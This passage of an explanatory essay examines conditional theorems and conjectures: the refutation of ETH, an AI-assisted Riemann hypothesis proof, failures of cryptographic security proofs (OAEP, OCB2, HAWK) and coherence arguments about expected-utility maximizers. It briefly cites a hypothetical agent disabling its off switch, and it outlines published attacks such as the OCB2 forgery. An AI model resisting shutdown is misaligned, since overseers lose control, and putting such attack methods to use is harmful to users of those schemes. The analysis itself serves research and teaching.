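The conditional results are all still correct. "If ETH holds, finding the largest clique is slow" is still a theorem, but because ETH is false, it no longer supports the claim that finding the largest clique is slow. Fortnow points out that the claim could still be true for other reasons. The consequences differ from problem to problem.

A clique is a set of points in a network that are all connected to one another. ETH implied that finding the largest clique among n points takes at least 2^(cn) steps for some c above 0. This claim is also false, because the clique problem can be rewritten as a 3-SAT puzzle whose number of variables is proportional to n, which the new algorithm can solve. Rewriting the traveling salesman problem this way adds far too many variables for the new algorithm to help, so the best known algorithm for it still takes about 2^n steps.

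Theorists can repair the argument about edit distance, which is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string of text into another. The textbook algorithm takes about n² steps for two strings of length n, and Backurs and Indyk proved that no algorithm can do substantially better unless SETH is false. Their proof uses another problem, orthogonal vectors, in which the task is to find two lists, among n lists of zeros and ones, that never have a 1 in the same place. SETH implies that this problem also takes about n² steps, but nobody has proved the converse, so orthogonal vectors could be hard even though SETH is false. Theorists can therefore keep the edit-distance theorem by assuming directly that orthogonal vectors is hard. This assumption has less support now that it depends on past failures to find a faster algorithm for orthogonal vectors.

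Long before 2026, some people had forgotten that such results were conditional. In a 2016 post, Fortnow replied to the computer scientist Moshe Vardi, who had complained about press reports that the algorithm for edit distance could not be improved. Those reports were wrong because they left out the theorem's "unless". Fortnow didn't dispute the logic, but thought slightly inaccurate publicity was better for the field than none.

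### The Riemann hypothesis

Bernhard Riemann formulated his hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the inputs at which the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, equals zero. According to the hypothesis, all of these inputs lie on a single line in the complex plane, apart from an easily described set. Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* that if this is true, mathematicians' estimate of how many primes lie below any given number is as accurate as it could be.

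Mathematicians had three kinds of evidence for the Riemann hypothesis, the simplest of which was numerical. According to *Levent Alpöge's AI-assisted Riemann proof claim* (2026), people had checked more than 12 trillion zeros, and all of them were on the critical line. A single exception would have refuted the hypothesis.

The Riemann hypothesis also has an analogue in which polynomials with coefficients from a finite number system replace the whole numbers, and a matching zeta function replaces Riemann's. André Weil proved a version of it in the 1940s, and Pierre Deligne proved a much more general one in the 1970s.

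The third kind of evidence was a random model. Each whole number with no repeated prime factor is given a score of +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. The Riemann hypothesis is true exactly when the running total of these scores up to x never grows much faster than √x. If the scores were coin flips, the total would behave this way.

The coin-flip model also gave the right answer where the numerical evidence was misleading. The Mertens conjecture is the stronger claim that the running total always stays strictly below √x in size. Nobody had found an exception, but a series of coin flips will eventually break that limit, so the model implied that the conjecture was false. Andrew Odlyzko and Herman te Riele disproved it in 1985, without identifying a number at which it fails.

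On November 20, 2026, the number theorist Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. His announcement is a four-page note accompanied by about 17 million lines of Lean. He chose not to release a written version, which was more than 250,000 pages long.

Alpöge describes the argument as a descendant of one that Stepanov used for the polynomial version. Stepanov's argument depends on counting zeros with multiplicity, that is, how many times over a function is zero at a point. Mathematicians detect multiplicity by differentiating, but it is hard to see what differentiating a whole number could mean. Claude suggested imitating multiplicity with a very long chain of operations called theta lifts. The polynomial version therefore supplied a plan for proving the hypothesis as well as a reason to believe it.

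A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They confirmed that it proves the version of the hypothesis that experts had already vetted for Lean's mathematical library, and ran it through several independently written checkers. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) reports his own checks of the proof and of a version that Luke Sernau and colleagues had cut to about 76,000 lines by November 25. Understanding the proof is taking longer than checking it. Rubinstein's 265-page draft guide for human readers still depends on thirteen statements that it doesn't prove.

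### Estimates that can change

The coin-flip model is a heuristic argument. In *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) tried to work out what makes such arguments reasonable. Their basic rule is to treat two quantities as independent until someone points out a connection, and then to revise the estimate.

Twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13, illustrate this well. Around a large number x, about one number in ln x is prime. If whether n is prime had no bearing on whether n + 2 is, there would be about 6,247 twin pairs below one million. But when n is odd, so is n + 2, and accounting for this doubles the estimate to 12,494. Allowing for divisibility by 3 lowers it to 9,370, and by 5 to 8,785. Making the same correction for every prime gives 8,248, and the true count is 8,169.

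Every step here is sensible, yet the first correction moves the estimate further from the truth. A valid proof, by contrast, stays valid whatever anyone adds to it. Christiano and his coauthors wanted an algorithm that takes a quantity and a set of heuristic arguments about it and returns a sensible estimate, even if the arguments were cherry-picked. They listed properties the algorithm should have but knew of no candidate with all of them.

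The problem was still open in early 2025, when Neyman proposed a narrower version in *A Computational No-Coincidence Principle*. It concerns reversible circuits that map 3n-bit strings to 3n-bit strings. In a random circuit of this kind, about 2ⁿ of the 2²ⁿ inputs that end in n zeros should produce an output that also ends in n zeros. It would be an outrageous coincidence if no such input did. Neyman conjectured that some fast program can verify a reasonably short explanation for every circuit with this coincidence, and that the same program would reject at least 99% of random circuits whatever explanation it was given. If he is wrong, a heuristic estimate can be badly off for no reason that anyone could efficiently verify.

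ETH never had a heuristic argument as good as the coin-flip model. The obvious candidate is a counting argument. There are vastly more yes-or-no problems than short programs, so a problem picked at random almost certainly has no fast algorithm. But the same reasoning applies to 2-SAT, where each condition mentions only two variables, and 2-SAT has a fast algorithm.

### Whether anyone could have told them apart

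Each conjecture is a claim that something doesn't exist, either a zero off the critical line or a fast enough algorithm. A computer can check zeros in order, one by one, but researchers can only look for a fast enough algorithm by trying to think of one. How strongly their failure supports ETH therefore depends on how likely they were to succeed if such an algorithm existed. Suppose somebody starts out 50% confident in ETH. If researchers would have had a 90% chance of finding a fast enough algorithm if one existed, their failure should raise that confidence to 91%. If they would have had only a 20% chance, it should rise to just 56%.

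The lower figure now looks closer to the truth. The annual competitions use puzzles small enough to fit in a computer, and on those an algorithm like OpenAI's is no better than trying everything, so the competitions could never have led anyone to it. Belief in a conjecture also discourages people from looking for a refutation. Erdős's unit distance conjecture proposed a limit on how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. After an OpenAI model refuted it, the mathematician Melanie Matchett Wood said in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* that belief in it had probably held people back. Andrew Sutherland told Scientific American that a reputation for difficulty can be self-fulfilling in the same way.

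Claims about AI often have the same form as ETH. One sufficiently capable agent without property P would refute the claim "Every sufficiently capable agent will have property P", but nobody can check every possible design. The lack of a known counterexample is weak evidence for the claim unless many people have looked hard in the right places. Cryptographers face a similar difficulty when they assume that a problem is hard.

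ETH did have a proved analogue of a sort. In 1988 Chvátal and Szemerédi showed that resolution, a standard method of reasoning about such puzzles, needs exponentially many steps on random ones. Their result covers the same problem as ETH but only one family of algorithms, and the refutation came from outside that family. The polynomial analogue of the Riemann hypothesis covered a different kind of number, but its proof contained an idea that carried over to the Riemann hypothesis itself.

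A conjecture with evidence like ETH's can still be true. The case for the unique games conjecture also rested mainly on failed attempts to refute it and a large body of conditional results, and OpenAI released a proof of it about three weeks before refuting ETH. Fortnow's *Open No More* (2026) lists the proof among the results in that release and notes that it has been formalized in Lean. The kind of evidence available was a good reason to be less sure of ETH and the unique games conjecture than of the Riemann hypothesis, but no one could have used it to tell which of the two was false.

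Some people had drawn this line between fields long before. Aaronson, in *The Scientific Case for P≠NP*, recounts an argument with the physicist Luboš Motl, who gave the Riemann hypothesis a probability of 99.9% but held that "partial evidence in discrete mathematics just cannot exist". Barak (2012), in *Truth vs. Proof in Computational Complexity*, argues instead that refusing to use such evidence is excessively skeptical. One true conjecture and one false one barely help to decide between these views. If experts' favored answers in computer science were no better than coin flips, exactly one of two would be right half the time. If the experts were right 80% of the time, this would still happen 32% of the time.

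The contrast looks clearer in hindsight than it was. If the two results had gone the other way, the Mertens conjecture would now seem like an obvious warning about the Riemann hypothesis, and ETH's many consequences would seem like an obvious sign that it was true.

A larger sample would give a better starting point. Suppose, for illustration, that a fifth of the famous conjectures that have been settled turned out to be false. Someone who knew nothing else about ETH would then give it an 80% chance of being true.

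Even a carefully counted share would be only a rough guide, because the problems that people and machines settle may not be typical. Fortnow notes that OpenAI's system solved under 10% of the problems it was given, so the 372 it solved in the October release came from more than 3,700. Some open problems also have no favored answer, and it isn't clear whether an algorithm that refutes a hardness assumption should count as a counterexample.

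Such a share would also already account for past failures. Famous problems are famous partly because people have tried for years to settle them, so decades of failed attempts are not a reason for somebody who starts from 80% to raise that figure.

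## Security proofs in cryptography

Most security proofs in cryptography are conditional. They assume that some problem is hard and conclude that no efficient attacker can break a particular scheme. The assumption can fail, as ETH did in October 2026. Cryptographers have published such proofs since the 1980s, and other people have tried to break the schemes for just as long, so there is a good record of how the proofs fail.

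### Turning an attacker into a solver

In public-key encryption, anyone can encrypt a message but only the holder of a private key can decrypt it. To prove a scheme secure, a cryptographer first has to define an attacker and say what counts as a win. Shoup, in *OAEP Reconsidered* (2001), gives the usual definition as a game:

1. The attacker receives the public key.
2. The attacker sends any ciphertexts it likes to a decryption service, which returns the messages inside.
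3. The attacker chooses two messages of equal length. An encryption service flips a coin, encrypts one of them and hands over the result, the target.
4. The attacker keeps asking for decryptions of anything except the target.
5. The attacker guesses which message the target contains.

Random guessing wins half the time. The scheme is secure if no efficient attacker does more than negligibly better.

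The cryptographer then chooses a problem to assume is hard. A common choice is reversing a trapdoor permutation, a scrambling function that anyone can compute but only someone with a secret can efficiently undo. RSA is the best-known example.

The last step is the reduction, which shows that an attacker that wins the game could be used to solve the hard problem. The cryptographer designs a solver that takes a scrambled value and runs the attacker in a simulated game with that value as the target. The solver has no private key, so it needs another way to answer the attacker's decryption requests. If the attacker can't tell the simulation from the real game, it wins as usual, and the solver works out the unscrambled value from what the attacker did during the game. Most reductions are "black box", meaning they use only the attacker's inputs and outputs, so they work whatever method the attacker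 uses.

This attacker is also an idealized agent, with one goal and no particular method. But the theorem covers every efficient attacker, including a clumsy one. A theorem about what a perfect maximizer does doesn't extend to imperfect maximizers in this way, because they may do something else. Conclusions in cryptography also get tested, whereas nobody can run a comparable test on an agent that doesn't exist yet. Designers publish their schemes in full, many people have reasons to break them, and anyone can see a practical attack run on a computer.

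### OAEP

In 1994 Mihir Bellare and Phillip Rogaway published OAEP, a method for turning any trapdoor permutation f into an encryption scheme. The version that uses RSA became the industry standard. OAEP relies on two hash functions, G and H, which are public functions with random-looking outputs. To encrypt a message x, the sender picks a random string r and computes the following, where ⊕ adds two strings bit by bit, so that adding the same string twice cancels out:

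s = G(r) ⊕ (x followed by a row of zeros)

t = H(s) ⊕ r

ciphertext = f(s followed by t)

The receiver undoes f, recovers r and then x, and rejects the ciphertext if the zeros are missing.

Bellare and Rogaway proved a property they called plaintext awareness. Roughly, an attacker who has only the public key can't produce a valid ciphertext without computing G(r) and H(s) itself. A solver that watches the attacker's hash computations can therefore recover the message and use it to answer decryption requests without the private key. They then stated, without proof, that plaintext awareness implies security against chosen-ciphertext attack.

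Shoup noticed that this covers only the requests an attacker makes before it sees the target. After that, the attacker may be able to use a value of G that the encryption service computed. It flips some message bits in s and adjusts t so that r stays the same. The new ciphertext decrypts to the target's message with those bits flipped. Because this ciphertext differs from the target, the attacker is allowed to ask for its decryption and can then flip the bits back. The attacker never computes G(r), so the solver can't read off the message.

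Because f scrambles t, the attacker can adjust t only if f has a certain weakness. Shoup could not show that any trapdoor permutation has this weakness, but he proved that some would have it if every algorithm could consult a particular oracle. A black-box reduction would still be valid with that oracle, so no such reduction can exist for OAEP in general.

RSA-OAEP was still secure, at least in the idealized model that Bellare and Rogaway had used. Shoup sketched a proof for RSA with exponent 3, using an algorithm by Don Coppersmith. Eiichiro Fujisaki and three colleagues soon extended the result to all exponents by showing that recovering s alone is as hard as inverting RSA completely. Shoup wrote that RSA-OAEP is secure "essentially by accident, rather than by design". He also designed a variant, OAEP+, that replaces the zeros with a hash of r and x, so that the receiver's check fails if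 someone flips bits in the message. He proved this variant secure for any trapdoor permutation.

The gap was mainly an interpretation error, since Bellare and Rogaway's theorem was correct but weaker than their claim. It could also be called a derivation error if the unproved implication counts as a step of the proof. The gap went unnoticed until Shoup circulated his paper in 2000.

The repaired proofs are also easy to overread. In the reduction for OAEP+, the solver's work grows with the number of times the attacker computes G multiplied by the number of times it computes H. An attacker that computes each function 2⁶⁰ times gives a solver that needs about 2¹²⁰ steps. Known methods are usually estimated to break 1024-bit RSA in about 2⁸⁰ steps, so such a slow solver wouldn't contradict the assumption that RSA is hard to break, and the theorem doesn't rule out the attacker. The reduction for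 RSA-OAEP with a general exponent is even less efficient, and Boldyreva (2009) notes in *Strengthening Security of RSA-OAEP* that it guarantees little security at practical key sizes.

OAEP also involved an application error. In the security game, the decryption service reveals only that it rejected a bad ciphertext. In 2001 James Manger pointed out that some real systems could also reveal why, through an error message or a delay, and that about a thousand such replies were enough to decrypt a message under a 1024-bit key.

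### OCB2

OCB2, published by Rogaway in 2004, is designed to encrypt messages under a shared key and detect tampering. It became part of an ISO standard in 2009. In *Cryptanalysis of OCB2*, Inoue and Minematsu (2018) write that people widely believed it was secure because of its proofs. They then show that an attacker can forge messages after seeing just one encrypted message.

OCB2 cuts a message into blocks and enciphers each one using a secret mask for its position. It adds the mask both before and after enciphering, except for the last block, where it adds the mask only before. A component called XEX* handles both cases, and Rogaway proved XEX* secure provided that nobody uses the same mask in both ways. His proof for OCB2 wrongly assumed that the scheme always meets this condition. Encryption does meet it, because each block in a message is either the last or not. But an attacker can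 submit a shorter ciphertext for decryption, so that a position in the middle of the original message is now at the end, and its mask is used in both ways.

Suppose the attacker knows a two-block message whose first block equals the code that OCB2 uses for the length of a full block. If E is the cipher, that block encrypts to E(code ⊕ mask) ⊕ mask. The attacker then submits a one-block forgery, for which the receiver computes E(code ⊕ mask). The two results differ by the secret mask, and the attacker can build the forgery so that this mask enters the receiver's checksum. The receiver then expects an authentication tag that the attacker can calculate from the second block of the original message.

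Inoue and Minematsu's attacks did not reveal the contents of messages, but by mid-November 2018 Iwata (2018), in *Plaintext Recovery Attack of OCB2*, had extended them to do that too. The cryptographer Bernstein (2018) called the story "terrifying". The attacks do not work on the related schemes OCB1 and OCB3, which never use one mask in both ways.

The theorem about OCB2, which stood for 14 years, was false because of a derivation error. *Cryptanalysis of OCB2* (Inoue, Iwata and colleagues, 2019) traces the error to restrictions on XEX* that OCB2 did not always satisfy. The theorem about XEX* is true, so checking only its proof would not have revealed the problem. A proof assistant would have caught the mistake, because applying the XEX* theorem would have required a proof that OCB2 satisfies those restrictions.

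### Random oracles

The proofs for OAEP and OAEP+ treat the hash functions as random oracles. A random oracle gives every new input an independent random output, which can be learned only by querying the oracle, whereas a real hash function is a short public program. Covering every efficient attacker makes a security theorem stronger, but assuming a perfect hash function helps the defender, so the theorem may overstate the security of the real scheme.

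In 1998, Ran Canetti, Oded Goldreich and Shai Halevi designed schemes that are secure with a random oracle but insecure with every real hash function. Roughly, they took a secure signature scheme and added a rule. Before signing a message, the signer runs it as a computer program and checks whether it outputs the hash of a certain input. If it does, the signer reveals the private key. No program short enough to send has a realistic chance of matching a random oracle's output, but when the scheme uses a real hash function, an attacker can send that function's code as the message and get the key.

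This is purely an application error, because the proof is correct but no real hash function meets its assumption. However, nobody would build that signer. Canetti, Goldreich and Halevi disagreed so much about what their result meant for practice that they wrote three separate conclusions. Shoup accepts that a random-oracle proof doesn't necessarily imply anything about real security, but thinks it is good engineering to design for such a proof when the alternatives are too slow.

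In 2025, Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov gave a less artificial example. They attacked a proof system of the kind blockchain companies use to check long computations. The system is secure with a random oracle, but they could make it accept false statements whatever hash function replaced the oracle. Their attack still needs a specially built computation that contains the hash function's code.

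### HAWK

HAWK is a digital signature scheme meant to resist quantum computers. Its designers submitted it in 2023 to a competition run by the US standards agency NIST, and by May 2026 it was the only scheme based on lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) to reach the third round. That July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that effectively halves HAWK's key strength. The model Claude Mythos Preview had found the attack in about 60 hours, for about $100,000, with occasional guidance from one researcher who was not a lattice expert. By Anthropic's count, HAWK had survived two years of expert review. Its designers withdrew it the day after Anthropic published the attack. According to their website, Hawk, simple fixes such as doubling the parameters would make the scheme uncompetitive.

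The attack on HAWK did not refute its security proof. The proof shows that anyone who can forge a signature can also solve the "one more shortest vector problem" (omSVP), in which the solver sees many short vectors from a lattice and has to produce a new one. Fehr and Huang write in *On the Quantum Security of HAWK* that "we prove the quantum security of the signature scheme HAWK", and add in the next sentence that this assumes omSVP is hard.

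Bos, Bronchain and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *HAWK*, the official specification, that omSVP "can be efficiently solved" at the sizes HAWK uses. Pulles, one of the designers, explains why in his slides. HAWK's private keys are so short that the vector (1, 0), which anyone can write down, counts as a solution. For the real parameters, the theorem therefore shows only that a forger could solve a problem that everyone can solve. Larger keys would have avoided this, but the designers wanted HAWK to be compact. They relied on the proof for confidence in the general design and on experiments with known attacks for confidence in the parameters.

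The designers also had to change the definition of omSVP. In 2024 Luo and colleagues found a symmetry of the lattice that made the original version easy to solve, so the designers excluded solutions obtained that way.

The security of actual HAWK keys therefore depended on an estimate of how much computation the best known attack needed. The specification's estimate was 2¹⁵⁰ elementary operations for HAWK-512 and 2²⁸⁸ for HAWK-1024. Straznickas and Weis, in *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*, lower these figures to at most 2¹⁰⁸ and 2¹⁸². Breaking either version is still impractical, but they recovered private keys for HAWK-256, a small version the designers had published as a target, in a few hours on a single server.

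Van Gent and Pulles had already published part of the attack in *HAWK: Having Automorphisms Weakens Key* (2025), which showed that knowing an additional symmetry of the lattice would halve the number of security bits, but they didn't have one. Earlier attacks all used complex conjugation, while the new one uses a different symmetry of the underlying number system. One of the AI workers on the project rejected the key idea as infeasible before another made it work. The cryptographer Matthew Green, in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), points out that the attack needed no fundamentally new mathematics, only a more thorough use of known tools. He thinks too few people have studied the hard problems behind public-key cryptography for anyone to be certain that no better attacks exist.

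NIST had called the assumptions behind HAWK and one other candidate "relatively novel", according to a message in the mailing-list thread *Announcement of the 3rd Round Onramp Candidates* (2026). Anyone who took the proof as a guarantee for HAWK-512 made an interpretation error. The estimate's failure was an application error, because recovering a real HAWK key was easier than the estimate assumed.

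The attack was easy to check, since anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers a key. Anthropic announced a second result at the same time, a faster attack on a weakened version of the AES cipher. That attack takes about 2⁸⁹ operations, so nobody can run it. Mythos found it in a week, and two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident it was correct.

### The dispute over "provable security"

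In 2004 Neal Koblitz, one of the inventors of elliptic-curve cryptography, and Alfred Menezes circulated *Another Look at "Provable Security"*, with OAEP as one of their main examples. They complained that few people check long security proofs, and that many reductions are too inefficient to guarantee anything at practical key sizes. Because the word "proof" suggests complete certainty, they preferred the humbler "argument", even for claims with a published proof. Jaffe and Quinn had wanted mathematicians to label their unproved claims.

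They were less worried about random oracles. They argued that if leading experts had tried their best to discredit the model and had produced only a signer that gives away its own key, there was more reason than ever to trust the model. That inference depends on how thoroughly the experts searched, and the 2025 attack on a more realistic system weakens it.

Goldreich replied to Koblitz and Menezes in 2006 with *On Post-Modern Cryptography*. He considered their article an attack on the scientific basis of the field and defended exact definitions and rigorous proofs. He was much harsher on random oracles than they were. He thought the random oracle model had done more harm than good because so many people mistook a proof in the model for a proof of real-world security. When Koblitz repeated his and Menezes's criticism in the *Notices of the American Mathematical Society* in 2007, several cryptographers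 wrote in to object. Ivan Damgård was milder that year, arguing that theorists and practitioners both often misunderstand what security proofs mean in practice.

A wrong proof can be worse than no proof if it persuades people to drop a precaution. In 2005 Hugo Krawczyk published HMQV, a protocol for agreeing on a secret key. Relying on its security proof, he left out a check on public keys that cautious users of an earlier protocol performed. Menezes found a mistake in the proof and attacks that the check would have prevented.

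Koblitz and Menezes were right that publication and wide use are poor substitutes for checking. The gap in OAEP lasted six years and the one in OCB2 lasted 14, although both schemes became standards and people had strong incentives to attack them. Goldreich's defense of exact definitions also holds up well, because Bellare and Rogaway had defined plaintext awareness precisely enough for Shoup to find the one kind of decryption request that their argument missed. Shoup's repair changed only the row of zeros.

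## Coherence arguments: must a capable agent maximize expected utility?

In the coffee example, the agent disables its off switch because it maximizes expected utility. The usual reason for expecting real machines to maximize expected utility is a coherence argument, which has two premises. The first is that an agent that can't be represented as an expected utility maximizer is liable to follow a dominated strategy, one that leaves it worse off in some respect it cares about and better off in none. The second is that a sufficiently advanced AI won't follow dominated strategies. Together they imply that such an AI will act as if it maximizes expected utility. Writers on AI risk often go on to argue that maximizers seek power, which requires further theorems.

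The AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued along these lines in 2007, and Yudkowsky popularized the idea. Yudkowsky describes a family of theorems of the form: if you are not "shooting yourself in the foot in sense X", other people can view you as having "coherence property Y". His example of incoherence is someone who pays a cent to throw a switch and then another cent to throw it back.

A preference cycle is the simplest case. Someone who has an apple and prefers pears to apples, oranges to pears, and apples to oranges will pay a cent for each of three trades and end up with the original apple and three cents less. Philosophers call this a money pump.

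### What the utility theorem proves

The best-known theorem in the family is by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, from the 1940s. It concerns preferences among lotteries, which are options that lead to various outcomes with known probabilities. It has four axioms:

- **Completeness.** Of any two lotteries, the agent finds at least one to be at least as good as the other.
- **Transitivity.** If L is at least as good as M, and M is at least as good as N, then L is at least as good as N.
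- **Continuity.** If the agent prefers L to M and M to N, then some gamble between L and N is better than M, and some other gamble between them is worse.
- **Independence.** If the agent prefers L to M, it also prefers a chance of L to the same chance of M when both gambles otherwise give N.

An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if some utility function represents them, meaning that the agent finds lottery L at least as good as lottery M exactly when L's expected utility is at least as high as M's. The function is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit.

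The proof builds the utility function from the agent's choices. Suppose the best outcome is a trip to Paris, the worst is staying home, and the agent is indifferent between a trip to Rome and a gamble with a 70% chance of Paris and a 30% chance of staying home. Paris then gets utility 1, home gets 0 and Rome gets 0.7. By independence, the agent is also indifferent to swapping Rome for that gamble inside any larger gamble. A coin flip between Paris and Rome is therefore as good as an 85% chance of Paris (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.85). Every lottery reduces to some chance of Paris in this way, and the agent prefers the lottery with the higher chance.

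The theorem is not about trades or losses, and it doesn't show that any particular agent satisfies the axioms. Getting from the theorem to the first premise of the coherence argument requires showing separately, for each axiom, that an agent loses something by violating it.

### The trouble with completeness

Thornley, in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), examined the theorems cited for the first premise and argued that none of them establishes it. Most of them, like von Neumann and Morgenstern's, aren't about dominated strategies. The Dutch book theorems do concern guaranteed losses, but they constrain only an agent's beliefs. The complete class theorem comes closest. Under that theorem, a policy is undominated exactly when it maximizes expected utility for some assignment of positive probabilities to the possible circumstances. But the theorem assumes that the agent's preferences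 are complete and transitive. Omohundro had also overlooked completeness in his derivation.

People can choose between options they don't rank, so the fact that an agent always has to do something doesn't show that its preferences are complete. Suppose a graduate can't decide between a job as a pilot and a job as a potter. If she were indifferent, an extra $1,000 a year for the pilot job would make her prefer it. If the extra money leaves her just as undecided, she has what Thornley calls a preferential gap, and her preferences are incomplete.

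The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested a money pump for such agents in 1997. The graduate prefers the pilot's job (A) to the same job at $1,000 less (A-minus), but has no preference between either of these and the potter's job (B). She starts with A. Someone offers her B in exchange for A, and then A-minus in exchange for B. Neither trade goes against her preferences, so she may accept both and end up with A-minus when she could have kept A.

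But her preferences also allow her to refuse. Thornley proposes never taking an option that is worse than one you have already turned down. The graduate has given up A, so under this rule she declines A-minus and keeps B. She gives up nothing she prefers by following the rule, because she never preferred A-minus to B.

Thornley also argues that the rule never makes an agent act against its preferences. If the agent has turned down A and must now choose between B and C, the rule could force a bad choice only if it excluded B for being worse than A, and C were worse than B. But then B and C would both be worse than A, and an agent that foresaw this would have chosen A. The argument assumes that strict preferences are transitive and that the agent knows which trades are coming and can reason backward from them. If an agent without such foresight suffers losses, Thornley blames its ignorance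 rather than its preferences.

This also weakens the case for the other axioms. A 2022 book by the philosopher Johan Gustafsson gives at least one money pump for every axiom, but the pumps for transitivity, continuity and independence assume completeness.

The first premise is therefore an interpretation error, like Bellare and Rogaway's claim about OAEP. According to Thornley, the error had gone uncorrected for more than a decade.

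### Replies to Thornley

Some commenters on Thornley's post objected to its title. One wrote that "coherence theorem" is a loose term, that Yudkowsky's pattern leaves it to the reader to judge what counts as shooting yourself in the foot, and that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem surely qualifies. Thornley answered that however people fill in X and Y in that pattern, either no such theorem exists or it can't play its part in the coherence argument.

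Another commenter said that critics had already made the same point in plainer words, by noting that nothing forces an agent to have preferences. The commenter also offered a small theorem that if an agent names a price for moving from any possible world to any other, and nobody can pump money out of it, then its preferences contain no cycles. Thornley accepted the proof but replied that having no cycles falls well short of maximizing expected utility. The theorem also assumes completeness, as the commenter acknowledged, because an agent that can price every move has no gaps in its preferences.

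A more substantial reply is that a capable agent would fill in the gaps in its preferences. John Wentworth and David Lorell argue this in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), which treats an agent with incomplete preferences as a committee whose members each have a utility function and a veto. Suppose one possible deal would give the first member 10 units of utility and take 1 from the second, another would do the reverse, and each has a 50% chance of coming up. If the members veto whatever hurts them, both get nothing. If they agree beforehand to accept either deal, each can expect 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 1 = 4.5 units. By agreeing, they settle how much of one member's utility is worth a unit of the other's, which fills in part of the gap.

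Thornley's rule doesn't secure these gains, because neither deal is worse than anything the committee has turned down. The reply works only if the agent's gaps have this committee structure and the agent can foresee such deals and stick to a plan. It also doesn't determine the exchange rate, since any rate between 10 to 1 and 1 to 10 would make both deals acceptable. The agent can follow the plan without changing its preferences, because it has no preference against accepting either deal when it arrives. To an observer, the agent's preferences would look complete, but only over the deals it had planned for.

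The philosopher Adam Bales examined the whole argument in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (*Philosophical Studies*, 2023). He concluded that it fails, though he thinks the way it fails is a useful guide to modeling advanced AI.

### What the machine-checked proofs checked

Nobody in this dispute doubts the utility theorem. *Von-Neumann-Morgenstern Utility Theorem* (Parsert and Kaliszyk, 2018) formalized it in the proof assistant Isabelle, and *From Axioms to Algorithms* (Li, 2025) did so in Lean. Li's code makes completeness part of the definition of a preference relation, though he calls it an idealization. Lean therefore verifies the theorem only for agents with complete preferences. Thornley and his critics disagree about whether advanced AI will have such preferences, which Lean can't check.

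Li's paper also shows how a formal statement can differ from what its author meant. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's continuity axiom applies when L is strictly better than M and M is strictly better than N. The printed version applies whenever L is at least as good as M, M is at least as good as N, and L is strictly better than N, so L and M can be the same lottery. Suppose an agent prefers an apple to an orange, L and M are both the apple, and N is the orange. The printed axiom then requires some gamble between the apple and the orange to be strictly better than the apple, but independence implies that every such gamble is worse. An agent with any strict preference therefore can't satisfy both axioms, so the theorem as printed covers only agents that are indifferent among all lotteries.

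The Isabelle version doesn't have this problem, because the continuity axiom in Parsert's *Theory Neumann_Morgenstern_Utility_Theorem* also allows gambles with a probability of exactly 0 or 1. Li reports checking that preferences based on a utility function satisfy all the axioms, but the code he prints checks only independence. Checking continuity the same way would have exposed the mistake.

The paper goes on to claim "machine-checked guarantees" for AI alignment. These rest on a definition of an AI with aligned preferences, which adds two main conditions to the utility axioms:

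- The safety condition applies to any lottery that risks a catastrophe. It requires some lottery that the AI finds at least as good. Every lottery is at least as good as itself, so an AI that longs for catastrophe passes.
- The deference condition is supposed to make the AI follow clear human preferences. Li's explanation in words is sensible, but the code has two lotteries the wrong way round. If humans rank q at least as high as p, the AI must rank p at least as high as q.

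With the faulty continuity axiom included, the only AI that fits this definition is one that is indifferent between a catastrophe and everything else.

Li also says he proved that reward models trained on human comparisons satisfy "core rationality axioms". The code states this result as an axiom, which Lean accepts without proof. The axiom requires sufficient data coverage, which the code defines as a dataset with at least one comparison. The function that should work out an agent's utilities returns 0 for every outcome, although comments in the code list utilities such as 0.85 for Apple stock.

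### Any behavior maximizes something

The AI researcher Rohin Shah has a different objection, which would apply even if the first premise were true. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, illustrates it with a creature that twitches on the ground. We can assign the creature a utility of 1 for doing exactly what it does in each situation, where a situation includes the entire history of the world, and 0 for doing anything else. The creature then maximizes expected utility. The same trick works for any behavior, so we can't infer what an AI will do, or that it is dangerous, just from the fact that it maximizes expected utility.

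Shah's objection implies that every agent fits some utility function, and Thornley's implies that some agents fit none, because they differ about what a utility function can depend on. If her gap is real, the graduate who gives up A and then refuses A-minus is not maximizing any function of the job she ends up with. But she can easily be maximizing a function of her whole history, including what she turned down.

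Wentworth and Lorell avoid Shah's trick in *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (2024) by letting utility depend only on the final state of a small, predictable world. Suppose an agent can move from any state to any other at every step but always stays where it is. If this policy is optimal from every starting state, then each state must be at least as good as all the others, so they must all be equally good. The policy therefore can't be optimal for any utility function that ranks one final state above another.

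This theorem shows that maximizing expected utility can rule out some behavior if the agent cares only about final outcomes. The theorem assumes that restriction rather than deriving it. Its example is also a weaker criticism than it seems, because an agent with a preferential gap between every pair of states might well stay in its current state, and would lose nothing it wanted by doing so.

Grace accepts that any behavior could be coherent in principle but thinks Shah's conclusion doesn't follow, because what matters is which behavior becomes more likely. She also argues that coherence depends on what an agent actually wants, not only on how an observer could describe its actions. She imagines an assistant that buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then takes a $1 discount for going only in the evenings. The owner now pays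 $6 for something no better than the original $5 deal. If the assistant wants to save money, it has a reason to change how it chooses, even though an observer could suppose that it likes this sequence of purchases.

Grace says pressure toward coherence could act in three ways: agents may correct themselves, designers may correct them, and coherent agents may outcompete incoherent ones. She guesses that this pressure makes agents more goal-directed, because an agent that stops working against itself wastes less effort. She doesn't know how strong it is, and points out that humans are still incoherent after hundreds of thousands of years.

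### Do language models become more coherent?

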